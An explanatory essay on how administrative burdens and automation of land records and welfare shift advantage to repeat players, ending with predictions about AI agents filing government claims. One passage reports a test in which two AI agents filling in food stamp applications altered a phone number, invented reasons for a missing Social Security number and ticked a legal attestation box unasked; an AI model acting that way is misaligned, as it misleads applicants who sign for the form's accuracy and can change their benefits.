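*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, a 1974 article by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, explains why wealthy parties tend to win in court even when the rules and judges are fair. It distinguishes "one-shotters", who go to court rarely, from "repeat players", who use the same procedure many times and learn from it. An injured driver is a one-shotter and the insurance company is a repeat player. The company has standard forms, specialist lawyers and friendly relations with the clerks. It can risk losing one case, and it can lobby to change the rules for later ones.

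A farmer may sell land once in a lifetime, while a developer may buy hundreds of plots. Venki borrowed at 60% interest to protect his family's whole claim, but for the developer the appeal was a routine business cost. Raman documents that developers have also lobbied for open land records, a new land acquisition law and a system of conclusive titles, under which the registry itself would settle who owns a plot.

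Galanter concluded that better rules alone would not help one-shotters much, because repeat players would master the new rules first. He thought organising was more promising, because an association of one-shotters could learn and bargain like a repeat player. The Dalit group at Marakkanam did roughly this.

His theory explains why developers would do well with Bhoomi, but it explains equally well why they did well with paper records, when knowing the right clerk mattered even more. So the theory alone can't show that computers widened the gap.

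### Brazil's self-declared registry

Brazil's Rural Environmental Registry, known by its Portuguese initials CAR, went further than Bhoomi in removing officials by having rural landholders declare their own boundaries online. The government created it to check whether farms obey forest law, and companies that promise not to buy soy from deforested land use it too. Enrolment does not establish ownership, but land grabbers increasingly use it to support illegal claims, according to *Land conflicts from overlapping claims in Brazil's rural environmental registry* (2024), a study in the journal *PNAS*.

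Brazilians call land grabbing *grilagem*, from the word for cricket, because forgers used to shut new deeds in a box with crickets until the paper looked old. *In the Amazon, a Public Area the Size of Uruguay is Threatened*, by the Brazilian research body IPAM (Amazon Environmental Research Institute), calls the CAR the modern cricket box.

The usual target is undesignated public forest, which belongs to the state but which no government has yet assigned to a park, an Indigenous territory or another use. To measure the problem, researchers lay the CAR's boundaries over a map of these forests and add up the area where the two overlap. The estimates vary:

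- O Eco's *Grileiros já tomaram quase 12 milhões de hectares de florestas públicas* reports a study that found almost 12 million hectares already in land grabbers' hands, or 23% of 49.8 million.
- For the end of 2020, Alencar, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon on Fire*, found 18.6 million hectares, or 32%. Another IPAM count for the same date gives just over 14 million, or 29%.
- By June 2025 the overlap was 32.7 million hectares, according to Lopes (2025), in *IPAM Researcher Says Allocating Public Forests Is Key to Curbing Land Grabbing*.

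Part of the variation comes from the forest map. Brazil's forest service compiles the official map but relies on various land agencies for data on how governments have assigned the land (Serviço Florestal Brasileiro, 2026). The 2024 edition showed 56.5 million hectares of undesignated forest in the Amazon, according to Repórter Brasil (2025), while Garrido (2025), in *In the Amazon, an area of forest the size of Bahia*, gives 50.2 million. On either total, private claims now cover more than half of this forest. The rise since 2020 is too large for differences in method to explain easily.

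In 2020, 72% of the deforestation in undesignated forests happened on land with a CAR claim, as Mongabay's *Protecting undesignated forests seen as key to slowing Amazon deforestation* (2021) reports. Claims covered about 32% of the area at the end of 2020, so claimed forest was disappearing roughly five times as fast as the rest. This doesn't prove that the registry caused the clearing, because someone who plans to clear forest has a good reason to register it first.

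A land claim gives no legal title, but it can become valuable if the law changes. In *Land grabbing in the Brazilian Amazon*, Carrero and colleagues studied a frontier region of 300,689 square kilometres, about the size of Italy. They found that 90.5% of the claimed land there conflicted with Brazilian law and that 45.8% of it lay in protected areas. By 2017, changes in the law had legalised 4.2% of the land claimed illegally in 2014 in the CAR, Brazil's rural environmental registry. The team expected planned changes to legalise at least 10% of the region, so speculators who can afford to wait may think their claims have a good chance of becoming legal.

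Brazil removed the official check on land claims without replacing it, and a self-declared form made it easy to claim unmonitored public land. It is less clear who the claimants are. Brasil de Fato, reporting on work by Imaflora, a Brazilian forest organisation, notes that overlap between a claim and public land is a sign of land grabbing but not proof of it. Some registrants may be families who have lived in the forest for decades, and the area figures do not separate them from speculators.

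The open registry has also made land grabbing easier to see, because claimants draw their own claims and researchers can map them. According to IPAM's *Brasil tem 18 milhões de hectares de reserva legal desmatados ilegalmente* (2026), the authorities cancelled 122,000 registrations in 2025 for breaking land rules. But it also reports that private claims overlap 78 million hectares of protected areas such as Indigenous lands, which suggests that registering a claim is much easier than removing one.

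### Can both accounts of Bhoomi be true?

Official surveys found that bribery almost vanished under Bhoomi, but Benjamin and colleagues found that it grew. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys covered only copies of records, while the fieldwork covered land transactions, which require someone to change the record.

In the Gulbarga study, 87% of the people who had got a record from a kiosk said it took less time than the old way, although changes and corrections had become slower. Only about half of the respondents had used a kiosk. A survey of kiosk users leaves out the other half, who may have included many of the people least able to travel.

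Bhoomi could also have cut the number of bribes while making some bigger. People have little reason to bribe an official for a copy that a machine prints for 15 rupees. But if only one version of the record is valid and only a few officials can alter it, each alteration is worth more. Venki's 120,000 rupees was far above the 10,000 that Chawla had mentioned for a deliberately ambiguous entry when records were on paper. This is one case, in an area where land had become very expensive. Long interviews and observation are good at showing how bribes come about but poor at estimating how common bribes are across a state.

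The location of the critics' fieldwork matters as well. Bhoomi covers only farmland. When an owner converts a plot to building land, a village council or city database is supposed to take over the record, but *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records* says that Bhoomi has no link to those databases. It cites a rough estimate that about 6.2 million owners may have converted land whose details are still in Bhoomi. Conversions tend to happen at the edges of growing cities, where the critics worked, so they studied the places where the records were probably at their worst and the most money was at stake. Someone studying cane growers in Mandya would have formed a much better opinion of the system.

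The finding about delay is dated, since undisputed changes are usually faster now than they were from 2003 to 2005. The critics' point about distant offices is stronger for corrections, because owners still have to request them in person.

### The database or the boom

The critics' most serious charge, that Bhoomi helped large developers acquire land, is also the hardest to test. Bangalore was booming, and according to Raman, large developers had entered its market by the mid-1990s, several years before Bhoomi opened. She accepts that they could get land information before Bhoomi.

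Other research on the city explains the dispossession with little or no mention of the database. In *Speculative urbanism and the making of the next world city*, Goldman argues that land speculation and the active dispossession of people on the rural edge had become the main business of government in Bangalore, and he connects this to the state's big development projects. Upadhya and Rathod, who did long fieldwork in several villages on the outskirts, emphasise caste in *Caste at the City's Edge*. If these accounts are right, villagers could have lost their land in much the same way with paper records.

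To separate the two causes, researchers would need a place that had a similar boom but no database. Karnataka has no such place, because the whole state switched within about two years, and Benjamin's team began its fieldwork only after the switch. Pakistan's Punjab introduced its reform in stages, which allowed a better test, and Beg found that land did not change hands there, which is evidence against the critics. But her result is an average across a mostly rural province, so there could still have been large effects around a few fast-growing cities. The credit gains in Andhra Pradesh fit the critics' argument somewhat better, since they went to townspeople who already had property to pledge as collateral.

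Bhoomi probably made it easier to find and assemble plots that developers already wanted. Their lobbying for open records suggests that they expected to benefit, but no study described here has measured how much land they got because of the database. Developers also lobbied the state to declare whole areas "IT corridors", according to Benjamin and Raman, and such a declaration could displace an entire settlement, whatever the land records showed.

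## The case that it depends on who still has to apply

Scholars of administrative burden ask who has to do the work of getting something from the state, whereas the argument over Bhoomi is mostly about who controls the record. They think automation helps the weakest people when it removes a step, and harms them when it keeps the step and leaves them to do it without a clerk's help.

Karnataka uses both automatic delivery, in which the state grants or renews something from data it already holds without an application, and self-service, in which citizens do online what a clerk used to do. A farmland sale automatically starts a mutation, but heirs still have to apply through an online form.

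When software makes the decision but people still have to apply, the service is self-service rather than automatic delivery. Norway's welfare agency, Nav, decides some claims for unemployment benefit and retirement pensions without human involvement, but only after people apply.

### Norway's child benefit

Norway pays a benefit to one caretaking parent of each child under 18, provided the parent is a legal resident. Since 1998 most parents of newborns have not had to apply for it. A new entry in the national resident register prompts Nav's system to open a claim. Nav tells the parent that the money is coming so that they can report any mistake, and caseworkers check new claims for irregularities. If nobody objects, payments start the month after the birth.

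*Can Computers Automate Welfare?* (Larsson and Haldar, 2021) explains why reformers like this design. A website helps only people who know about it and can use it. In a 2021 survey cited in *Digitalization of the welfare state* (Schøyen, Halvorsen and Lokna), 3% of Norwegian adults did not use the internet and 11% had very low digital skills. Neither group is at a disadvantage if there is no form to fill in.

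In 2019 the system awarded the benefit to 36,583 people, and another 16,840, or 31.5% of the total, got it by applying. Parents have to apply if the mother is not on the register as living in Norway, if the child was born abroad, or if the entitlement starts after the child is six months old. The same goes for foster parents, parents who share custody, single parents who may qualify for a higher rate, and couples where the father has received the benefit for other children.

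Larsson (2020), in *Digitization or equality*, found that low-income citizens disproportionately end up in this second group. According to Université Laval's French-language summary of the study, *L’accès inégal aux services publics en ligne*, he compared the rate of automatic awards with the share of households living on less than 60% of the median income, and found fewer automatic awards where more households were poor. This comparison cannot show that any particular poor family was more likely to have to apply, but the list of exceptions makes it plausible, since single parents and recent migrants tend to have less money.

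In the 2018 data, Nav rejected 2.2% of automatic claims and 13.3% of manual ones. Manual applicants were nine times as likely to go through a review and more than twice as likely to have to apply again. The gap in rejection rates does not measure wrongful exclusion, because some manual applicants presumably did not qualify and Larsson could not separate rejected applicants from those who gave up halfway. His data also leave out parents who never applied.

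These families have to do what they would have had to do without automation, so it would be too strong to say that automation harmed them, but most other parents no longer have to do it. Larsson and Haldar accept that a partly automated system can be better than the one it replaced. They object that a benefit which matters most to poorer families now takes the least effort for settled couples with ordinary paperwork.

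### Leaving people to do it themselves

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first US state to attach a work requirement to Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to work 20 hours a week, take part in an approved activity such as training or volunteering, or qualify for an exemption. They had to report this every month, at first only through a website. Anyone who failed to comply or report for three months lost their insurance. By the time a federal judge halted the rule in spring 2019, 18,000 adults had lost coverage, according to Sommers, Chen and colleagues in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*.

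The rule does not seem to have increased employment. Employment in the age group fell from 42.4% to 38.9% between 2017 and 2018, and it fell by about as much in the comparison groups, according to the Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that helped pay for an earlier study by the same team. A third of the people in the target group had not heard of the rule, and people without a high school diploma were especially likely to be unaware of it, Medical Xpress (2019) reported. Fewer than half of the people the state told to report did so regularly. When asked why not, 32.3% said they had no internet access and 17.8% said the process confused them, according to Community Catalyst's *Study Confirms Work Reporting Requirements in Arkansas Don't Work*, an advocacy group's summary.

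The website was only part of the problem, because people who had never heard of the rule would not have reported by telephone or at a counter either. Arkansas introduced the rule and online-only reporting at the same time, so the figures cannot show how many people would have kept their insurance if a clerk had taken the reports.

#### Indiana without caseworkers

Indiana's experiment is more useful here because the eligibility rules stayed the same, and the main change was that people lost their caseworkers. Governor Mitch Daniels complained of errors, fraud and poor service in the state's welfare offices, and officials worried that personal relationships between caseworkers and recipients invited fraud. Reformers in India had made much the same case against the village accountant.

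In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals. From October 2007, according to *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023), people in the first counties applied online or through a call centre. Staff took tasks from a computerised queue and callers spoke to a different person each time, whereas a caseworker had previously guided the same families through the whole process.

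Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the letter refusing benefits did not say what the mistake was. People had to send in documents again because the state's copies were on paper. The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She lost her benefits even though she rang the call centre to explain.

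The state stopped the rollout in January 2009, when the system covered 59 of its 92 counties. Wu and Meyer could therefore compare enrolment between those counties and the rest, using the records of nearly 3 million recipients. Enrolment fell in all three programmes they studied, but by very different amounts.

| Programme | How often recipients renew | New recipients still enrolled after a year | Fall in enrolment one year after automation |
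|---|---|---|---|
| Cash welfare for families | Every 6 months, and they must report all income changes | 30% | 24% |
| Food stamps | Every 6 to 12 months | 52% | 15% |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 76% | 4% |

New enrolments fell by similar amounts in the three programmes. The programmes differed in how many people dropped out, and Wu and Meyer attribute much of that difference to the burden of renewing. The more often people have to prove that they qualify, the more chances they have to lose a document or miss a call. Enrolment fell more in poorer counties. Four years after the state had scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere.

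A defender of self-service could fairly reply that Indiana bought a bad system, and that fewer people would have dropped out if someone had answered the phone. Studies of office closures come closer to isolating the effect of losing in-person help.

#### When the local office closes

The US Social Security Administration runs field offices that help people fill in claims for disability benefits but do not make the medical decision. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied 118 closures by comparing areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10%, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%, so the people who were deterred from applying were more likely than the average applicant to have qualified.

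Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school, by 7% among high school graduates and by 5% among college graduates. They also fell more among low earners, by 11% among people who had been earning less than $5,000 a year compared with 4% among those who had been earning over $25,000.

Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the drop to crowding at the remaining offices, 4% to longer drives, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. Online applications, which only one of the two disability programmes accepted, rose by 14%, mostly among high school graduates. Many of the people who didn't switch to applying online seem to have stopped applying.

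In Canada the effect was large but spread more evenly. British Columbia cut its welfare offices from 128 to 64 as it moved the work to telephones and a website. Hicks (2025), in *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-Up and Targeting*, found that a closure cut the local welfare caseload by 11.5%. Applicants still had to take signed documents to a government office in person. One applicant with severe depression and hepatitis had to produce, among other things, bank, mortgage and credit card statements, a property tax assessment and papers from a sibling's estate.

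The declines were larger among people who had never claimed before, which suggests that offices had been teaching newcomers how the system worked. But Hicks found declines at every level of education and little overall change in who received welfare. If anything, the young and healthy dropped out somewhat more. The number of people on disability assistance hardly changed.

Other studies also have mixed results. Bitler, Cook and colleagues (2025) found that food stamp use in a US neighbourhood fell by 7% to 9% in the two years after a nearby office closed. *The unexpected impact of geographic access on take-up of social benefits*, by Dahan and Tarshish, found that opening or closing offices in Israel between 1993 and 2021 had no significant effect, even for benefits that people had to apply for. Losing in-person help usually reduces take-up, but the evidence that it does so most among the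 least educated comes mainly from the American disability programmes.

### Do burdens keep out the people who need help least?

Some economists would not regard all of these losses as failures. A government usually can't see how badly someone needs money, and a tiresome procedure may help it find out. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) imagine a payment worth 100 units of well-being to one person and 10 to another. If the trouble of claiming takes away 11 units, only the first will claim. The government doesn't have to investigate either person, and it can afford to pay more to those who still claim. Nichols and Zeckhauser call such burdens "ordeals". People who work on policy now often use the word "friction" for any burden or step that discourages requests.

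The argument holds only if, as Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves state, the ordeal is substantially more of a burden for impostors than for the people the programme is meant to help. A queue may meet this condition, because an hour is worth more to someone with a well-paid job. A complicated form may not. Suppose the needier applicant reads badly, so that the form is a burden of 120 units for her but only 5 for the other applicant. She gives up and he gets the money. Deshpande and Li show that the model's prediction reverses when the burden is mental effort instead of time.

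Self-service is hard to defend as a useful filter. Putting a procedure online mostly saves time and demands skill, so it shortens the queue for people who had the least reason to mind it and adds an obstacle for people who struggle with forms.

#### The Pennsylvania trial

The best test is a randomised trial reported in *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019). It covered about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid, and so probably qualified for food stamps, but did not receive them. A third got a letter saying that they probably qualified, with a number to call. Another third got almost the same letter, but the number was for a charity whose staff filled in the application, helped collect the documents and dealt with follow-up questions. The rest got nothing.

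After nine months, 6% of the people who got nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who could also get help. The letter alone cost about $20 for each extra person enrolled, and the letter with help cost about $60.

The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help were less needy than those who enrolled on their own, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would have predicted. They qualified for smaller payments and had been in hospital less. They were also more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo conclude that this reduced the social value of both interventions.

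But two other results from the trial support the other side. In all three groups, about three-quarters of applications succeeded, so the letters did not bring in many ineligible applicants. About 70% of the people who got a letter never called, and few of them enrolled. They looked needier than the callers on all the same measures.

People who are offered help still have to open a letter, believe it and pick up the phone. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that needier people underestimate their benefits by more, which would make them less likely to apply. Making an application easier will probably always draw in more capable people first, so the trial is better evidence that easier applications have limits than that hard ones have merits. It did not test enrolling people without asking them.

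An experiment in Indonesia tested something close to that, and its result challenges the case for automatic delivery. Deshpande and Li describe how Alatas and colleagues studied a welfare programme that had been enrolling households automatically. When households had to apply in person instead, richer ones were more likely to stay away, and the money was better targeted at the poor.

#### Joining and staying on

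Wu and Meyer's data from Indiana help explain why these studies disagree. The automated system discouraged less needy people from joining the programmes, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would expect. But among people already enrolled, it pushed out the needier ones, who had lower incomes, less education and more disabilities.

The proposed explanation is that different people face the procedure at application and at renewal. New applicants include some with little need, who will not put up with much trouble for a small payment. Most of them have left by the first renewal, so the people who fail then are likely to be those who cannot manage the paperwork.

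*Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021), a study of food stamp renewals, supports this. People whose renewal interviews fell later in the process had less time to reschedule a missed one, and they were 22% less likely to renew successfully. Most of those who dropped off re-enrolled quickly, but a quarter stayed off food stamps for more than a year. The people who lost out were as needy as the average participant, so the later interviews did not direct the money to those who needed it most.

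There is a reasonable case for some friction when people first apply, at least if it takes time rather than skill, but very little case for it at renewal. Renewal is also the easiest stage to handle without an application, because the state has already checked these people once and has a file on them.

### Medicaid from 2027

Medicaid already works partly in this way. Federal rules require a state to check the data it has, such as wage records, before it sends somebody a renewal form. If the data show that the person still qualifies, the state renews the insurance without asking for anything. Someone with a regular payslip will pass this check more easily than someone who cleans houses for cash, even if the cleaner earns less.

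A 2025 federal law will make these checks matter much more. From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to show 80 hours a month of work, training or volunteering, or prove that they are exempt. States must confirm this from payroll and other data where they can, and ask the person only where they can't. These adults will also have to renew their coverage every six months instead of every year.

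States are therefore building systems that could work like Norway's for some people and like Arkansas's for others. An employee at a large supermarket may never notice the new rule, because her employer reports her hours or wages. A man who does odd jobs or looks after a sick parent will probably have to send in evidence. Indiana's results suggest that six-monthly renewals will also cause some people to lose their insurance, because renewing more often gives them more chances to fail. The number of people who lose insurance they still qualify for will depend heavily on how many people's eligibility a state can confirm without contacting them.

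### What the state can't see

Automatic delivery reaches only people whose data are complete, and even an accurate record may lack information that the rule requires. An automatic system can also turn an old error in the data directly into a decision.

Larsson and Haldar think every agency faces a trilemma. It wants its automatic system to pay everyone who qualifies, to pay nobody who does not, and to apply a law that lawmakers wrote without the computer in mind, but it can have only two of the three. Nav chose to avoid wrong payments and left the law alone, so it leaves out many parents who qualify. It could instead pay everyone who might be entitled according to the register, but then some families would have to notice that they had been paid by mistake and return the money. Lawmakers could also exclude foreign workers from the benefit, which would simplify the software but deny those workers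 help.

The trilemma is real but a bit too stark, because an agency has options between paying automatically and handing out a blank form. For most of the parents Nav leaves out, the register already contains the necessary data, and the agency is unsure about only one or two points. It could ask about those and fill in the rest, so parents would still have to apply but with a much shorter form.

An automatic system can also get worse even if nobody changes it. When Nav's system was new, a smaller share of parents fell into the excluded groups. More foreign workers have since moved to Norway, so the same software, under much the same law, now covers a smaller share of families.

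Birth is an easy case, because hospitals and registrars record it for everyone. Disability is much harder, because, as Deshpande and Li point out, the US government collects no data on who is disabled except by asking people who apply. It therefore has few ways to find a severely disabled person who doesn't apply. The state also has to ask people about cash earnings and unpaid care. When it has to ask, it can either leave people to apply on their own or pay someone to help them. Hicks cites an experiment by Castell and colleagues in which assigning a social worker to help with applications raised take-up by 31%.

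## Two predictions about AI that deals with the state for people

Personal help gets more people through an application, but somebody has to pay the helper. People with money hire an accountant or a lawyer, while others turn to relatives or a charity, or get no help. Chatbots now do some of this work for free. An AI agent, a system that carries out steps for a user, can go further by finding the right service, filling in its form and following up for a reply.

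Optimists predict that AI will give everyone the kind of adviser that only some people could afford before. Pessimists predict that people who already had good advisers will get more and better AI and pull further ahead. Neither side has much evidence about results yet. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Administrative Burden and Algorithmic Equity*, the sociologist Steven Lauterwasser has funding for a randomised trial that will compare AI with human helpers in enrolling people for benefits. The stated reason for the trial is the lack of rigorous evidence.

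### An adviser for everyone

An official who handles food stamps can consult thousands of pages of manuals, court decisions and federal guidance that few applicants could get through. Propel's *Benefits navigation and the potential of AI* argues that AI can close this gap, because the cost of reading long documents and applying them to one person's case "appears to be approaching zero". Propel makes an app for Americans who receive food stamps, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. But reading rules and writing letters is a large part of what advisers charge for, and AI makes both much cheaper.

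*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches what AI agents can do, at least in principle, to the three burdens of dealing with the state that Moynihan and colleagues identified.

| Kind of cost | What troubles people | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Complex rules | Summarise them in plain language |
| Learning | Doubt about whether they qualify | Compare their details with the rules |
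| Learning | Not knowing that a benefit exists | Watch for benefits and alert them |
| Compliance | Forms and legal writing | Draft the text from their details |
| Compliance | Confusing websites | Find the way through |
| Compliance | Supporting documents | Find, format and attach them |
| Compliance | Deadlines and follow-up questions | Keep track and reply |
| Psychological | Explaining the case to each new official | Keep the whole history of the case |
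| Psychological | Not knowing what is happening | Check progress and report when they need to act |
| Psychological | Repeated humiliating contact | Deal with refusals and follow-up calls |

Savita, whose brother leaves her off the family tree, could use several of these. An agent might check her father's land record every morning and warn her of pending changes, if the state published them in a form the agent could read. It could explain the 15-day limit and write her objection. She would still have to take the objection to a government office with proof that she is Basappa's daughter, which the agent couldn't supply if no such document existed.

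AI systems are also better at explaining services than at using them. Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) tested both abilities in 166 countries for *RADAR*, a World Bank study. They asked four AI models plain questions about 20 services, such as how to renew an ID, and scored the answers out of ten for detail and use of official sources. They also had agents look for the official website and try to reach the page for ordering a birth certificate. The explanations scored higher than the agents' average in every country. The mean gap was 2.37 points, and it was about as large in rich countries as in poor ones.

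The gap's consistency across countries is meaningful, but its size doesn't mean much because the two tests used different tasks and scoring rules. Jordan and colleagues checked only whether official sources backed the explanations, not whether the explanations were right. Some website operators deliberately blocked the agents, which can be a sensible security measure. Learning costs will therefore probably fall before compliance costs.

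Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes a test in which staff asked two consumer products, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, to fill in food stamp (SNAP) applications for an invented woman in California and Florida. Both agents found the right website and the right programme. One uploaded a bank statement, and the other noticed that the statement's balance did not match the application.

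Both agents also guessed when they should have asked. The staff had given a phone number with too many digits, and each agent cut it to ten. When asked for the applicant's Social Security number, which nobody had given them, they made up reasons why she had none. They also ticked a box confirming that she had read a legal statement. Neither finished within an hour without help.

Propel tested two products informally and did not design the test to be repeatable. Agents are improving quickly, so slowness and wrong clicks are likely to be temporary. Guessing is more serious, because a wrong answer about income or marital status can change how much someone receives, and the applicant has signed for its accuracy.

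### Who uses AI for this now

About 1% of requests to Gemini, Google's chatbot, are for help dealing with government, according to Schmitz and colleagues. The figure comes from Google's own research, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which classified the subjects of 14.65 million anonymised conversations and requests from two weeks in April 2026.

One per cent is more than it sounds, because people spend very little of their time on government business. In the United States, government business had a share of non-work conversations almost twenty times its share of people's time. About half of the conversations about government happened outside normal office hours, which matters to people who would lose pay if they rang an office during the day.

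Most of these conversations are not about benefits. *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* (Armstrong, 2026) reports Google's breakdown, in which 40.1% concerned licences, fines, fees and taxes, 26% concerned civic duties such as voting and jury service, and 16.5% concerned finding agencies and regulations. Only 15.4% concerned social services, or about one Gemini request in 650 if the 1% figure is right. Google's chatbot and its AI search each have roughly a billion monthly users, so the number of people involved could still be large. The data do not show whether any of them got what they wanted.

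Surveys instead measure the share of people who have tried it. *New Australian research reveals awareness gap in digital government services* (Publicis Sapient, 2025) reports that 21% of Australians used generative AI to find information about government services. Jordan and colleagues cite a figure of 29% among people who use AI every day. Publicis Sapient, a consultancy that sells digital services, surveyed 5,250 people online in April 2025, so it missed people who are not on the internet. The share has probably grown since then.

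Many other people do not use AI at all. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February of that year. About half never used a chatbot, and neither did about three-quarters of those aged 65 and over, who depend heavily on the state for pensions and health care. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how. About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. A free AI adviser does little for people who do not want to use it, unless a relative or a charity worker uses it for them.

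Use also rises with income, at least at work. Iscenko and colleagues found that the median salary in the occupations using Gemini, weighted by conversations, was about $83,000, roughly $20,000 above the national median. Across countries, a 1% rise in income per head went with a 0.9% rise in use. Neither figure measures who uses AI to deal with the state, but they give little reason to expect the poorest to be the first to do so.

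### A better adviser for some

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for differences in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality and number. They think cheap, capable agents could narrow the gap, but they also explain how it could widen even if everyone had an agent.

They separate three dimensions. Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. This depends on whether companies offer one in the person's country and whether the person can afford it, understand it and use it in a language they know. A person may have access to a chatbot that answers questions but not to an agent that can act.

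An agent's quality covers how well it reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which outside systems it can use, and how it tends to behave. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and access to outside systems to matter most for inequality. Reasoning may become cheap for everyone while a few companies still control connections to databases and official websites. An agent that reasons well about Savita's case is of limited use to her if it cannot see the land record.

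Quantity is the number of agents a person or organisation can run at once. A farmer with one plot needs one agent for an afternoon. A developer could set hundreds of agents to watch every plot around a city for an owner's death, a new loan or a dispute, and to write to any heirs the same day. Bhoomi made each record easy to look up, but a person still had to do it. Sharp and colleagues point out that returns fall when many agents are much alike, because they repeat the same work. That limits the advantage in solving one hard problem, but hardly at all in watching a thousand separate plots.

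Earlier arguments about a digital divide concerned who had a computer, an internet connection and the skill to use them. Sharp and colleagues see two ways in which AI agents differ from these technologies. People delegate to agents, so running many of them is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. Agents can also compete directly, by negotiating, bidding or arguing against one another. Someone with a slow internet connection could still fill in the same form as everyone else, but someone with a weak agent could lose to a stronger one without knowing they were competing.

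Several studies of people using AI at work found that it helped the least experienced most, which gives the optimists some support. Sharp and colleagues doubt that this will carry over to agents that handle a whole task with little human input. Results also depend on users' own skills, such as knowing which facts matter and noticing a wrong answer. People with few alternatives may come to depend on their agents most, and so suffer most when an agent fails.

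How much the availability, quality and quantity of agents matter depends on the service. A pension with clear rules pays the same amount to everyone with the same record, and each person can claim it only once, so availability matters a great deal but a second agent adds nothing. Sharp and colleagues accept that a "good-enough" agent may serve for most everyday uses. Quality matters more when an official has to weigh arguments, and quantity matters more when a party can make many claims, as developers and claims firms do.

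### When is a claim worth filing?

Schmitz and colleagues use a simple rule, taken partly from Nichols and Zeckhauser, that people file when the benefit they expect is greater than the burden of filing. They accept that individuals often do not behave this way but think the rule describes large groups fairly well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim is worth 500 and has a 0.4 chance of success, so on average it brings in 200. Filing costs a labourer 300, counting lost pay, travel, worry and hours spent on a form he finds hard to read. It costs a consultant 50, so only the consultant files. AI then cuts the cost to 20 for both, and both file. The agency now has twice as many claims to process, so it starts to require a visit in person, which costs the labourer 250 and the consultant 60. The consultant then pays for a better agent, which raises his chance of success to 0.6 and the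 average value of his claim to 300.

| | Labourer | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 200 − 300 = −100, does not file | 200 − 50 = 150, files |
| Both use the same AI | 200 − 20 = 180, files | 200 − 20 = 180, files |
| The agency requires a visit | 200 − 20 − 250 = −70, does not file | 200 − 20 − 60 = 120, files |
| The consultant has a better agent | −70, does not file | 300 − 20 − 60 = 220, files |

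The labourer ends up with nothing, as he started, while the consultant has gone from 150 to 220, less whatever the better agent costs him. The visit alone left the consultant worse off than before AI. He came out ahead because his agent improved and the labourer could not file. If the labourer had the better agent too, his claim would be worth 300 against costs of 270, so it would be barely worth filing.

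The extra 0.2 chance is worth 100 on a claim of 500, so an agent that cost the consultant 150 would not be worth buying for this claim alone. A firm that files a thousand similar claims could spread the price over all of them, which is one reason better agents may benefit repeat players more than rich individuals.

The result depends on who finds the visit harder. If it cost the consultant 250 and the labourer 60, it would direct the money to the labourer, as Nichols and Zeckhauser's ordeals are meant to. But most of the evidence suggests that the visit is harder for people like the labourer, as the closures of American disability offices showed. In a 2024 survey of Australian adults, 33% of lower-income households found online government services hard to find, use or understand, compared with 23% of higher-income households, according to FST's *Cost of living crisis expands ‘digital divide’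 gap*. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that friction in general deters poorer people and those with weak digital skills more than others.

The rule also assumes that both men know the claim exists and can estimate their chances. Someone who has never heard of a benefit can't decide whether to claim it, so an agent that told him about it could matter more than one that saved him time. The example also doesn't explain why the better agent wins more often. It may find a document that proves the consultant is entitled, which leads the agency to a better decision, or it may only write more persuasively, which leads to a worse one.

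### Claims judged singly and contests for a fixed pot

So far the consultant's better agent has not directly harmed the labourer, because the agency judges each claim on its own. Pensions and disability benefits are meant to work this way. Housing lists, scholarships and grant schemes do not, because places are limited, so when one applicant gets a place, another goes without.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 consultants are the only applicants for 40 grants of 500. Each has a 0.4 chance, as before. AI then lets 100 labourers submit applications that are just as good, and everyone's chance falls to 0.2. An application is now worth 100 on average, or 80 after the filing cost. The labourers therefore gain 80 each, while the consultants' gain falls from 150 to 80. If the consultants then buy agents that make them twice as likely to win as a labourer, they take about 27 of the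 40 grants. A labourer's chance drops from 0.2 to about 0.13, even though his application is as good as before. If the labourers buy the same agents, everyone's chance returns to 0.2, but they have all paid for the agents.

In a contest, labourers do gain, as the optimists predict, but consultants lose as a result, so there will be opposition. The pessimists' case becomes stronger, because a gap in quality now harms the people with the worse AI.

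A benefit that the state judges claim by claim can turn into a contest without anyone changing the rules. Governments often set budgets on the assumption that many people will not claim. Schmitz and colleagues cite Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which ties its budgets to past take-up. In the invented example, 100 consultants filing alone would cost the agency 20,000 on average, and the bill doubles when 100 labourers join them. If the government will not spend more than 20,000, it can halve the payment to 250. Each claim is then worth 100 on average, as in the contest for grants. Staff time can also run short, and a long queue delays everyone in it.

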